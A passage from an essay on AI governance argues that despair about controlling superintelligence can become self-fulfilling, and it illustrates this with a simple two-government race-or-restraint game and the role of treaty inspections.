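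If enough officials believed that nobody could govern superintelligence, they might stop trying, and governance would fail for that reason. O'Sullivan describes a similar effect, "learned helplessness", in which citizens conclude that they must leave the future to engineers. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues more generally that stories about AI risk constrain what governments decide and do. The pessimists would have predicted the failure correctly but been wrong about its cause, since officials could have succeeded if they had believed otherwise.

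This could happen in a simple model where two governments each choose whether to hold back or race. Each government values both holding back at 10, racing alone at 8, both racing at 4, and holding back alone at 0. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 10*q* to it and racing is worth 8*q* + 4(1 − *q*), or 4 + 4*q*. Holding back is therefore better only if *q* is above two-thirds. Two governments that trust each other this much will both hold back, and two that don't will both race, so in each case their expectations will seem to have been right.

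But if racing while the rival holds back is worth 12 instead of 8, a government does better by racing whatever it expects the rival to do. Pessimism about voluntary restraint is then accurate, and more trust would only expose a government to betrayal. Inspections can reduce the value of racing alone, perhaps from 12 back to 8, if a government that cheats can expect inspectors to catch it early. A government's best choice then depends again on what it expects the rival to do. Pessimism can also prevent governments from funding the inspection technology that would make trust reasonable.

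People can fear the danger without giving up on a remedy. Amodei, in his warnings, and the employees, in their letter of July 2026, raised alarm but also asked for action. Despair is more harmful because it can discourage officials from preparing. In the example with a 55 per cent chance of failure, if officials prepared so little that the chance of failure in a slow take-off rose from 40 to 60 per cent, the total would rise to 69 per cent.

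Believing that global governance is impossible can do harm, but that doesn't make the belief false. Still, officials who can't tell whether governance is impossible or just very hard should usually plan as if it is very hard, because their plans can make a difference only in that case. The exception is a plan that would do harm if it failed, such as a pause by one country while its rivals kept building. Governments can reduce that danger by negotiating a treaty that takes effect only once all the leading countries have joined and admitted inspectors.
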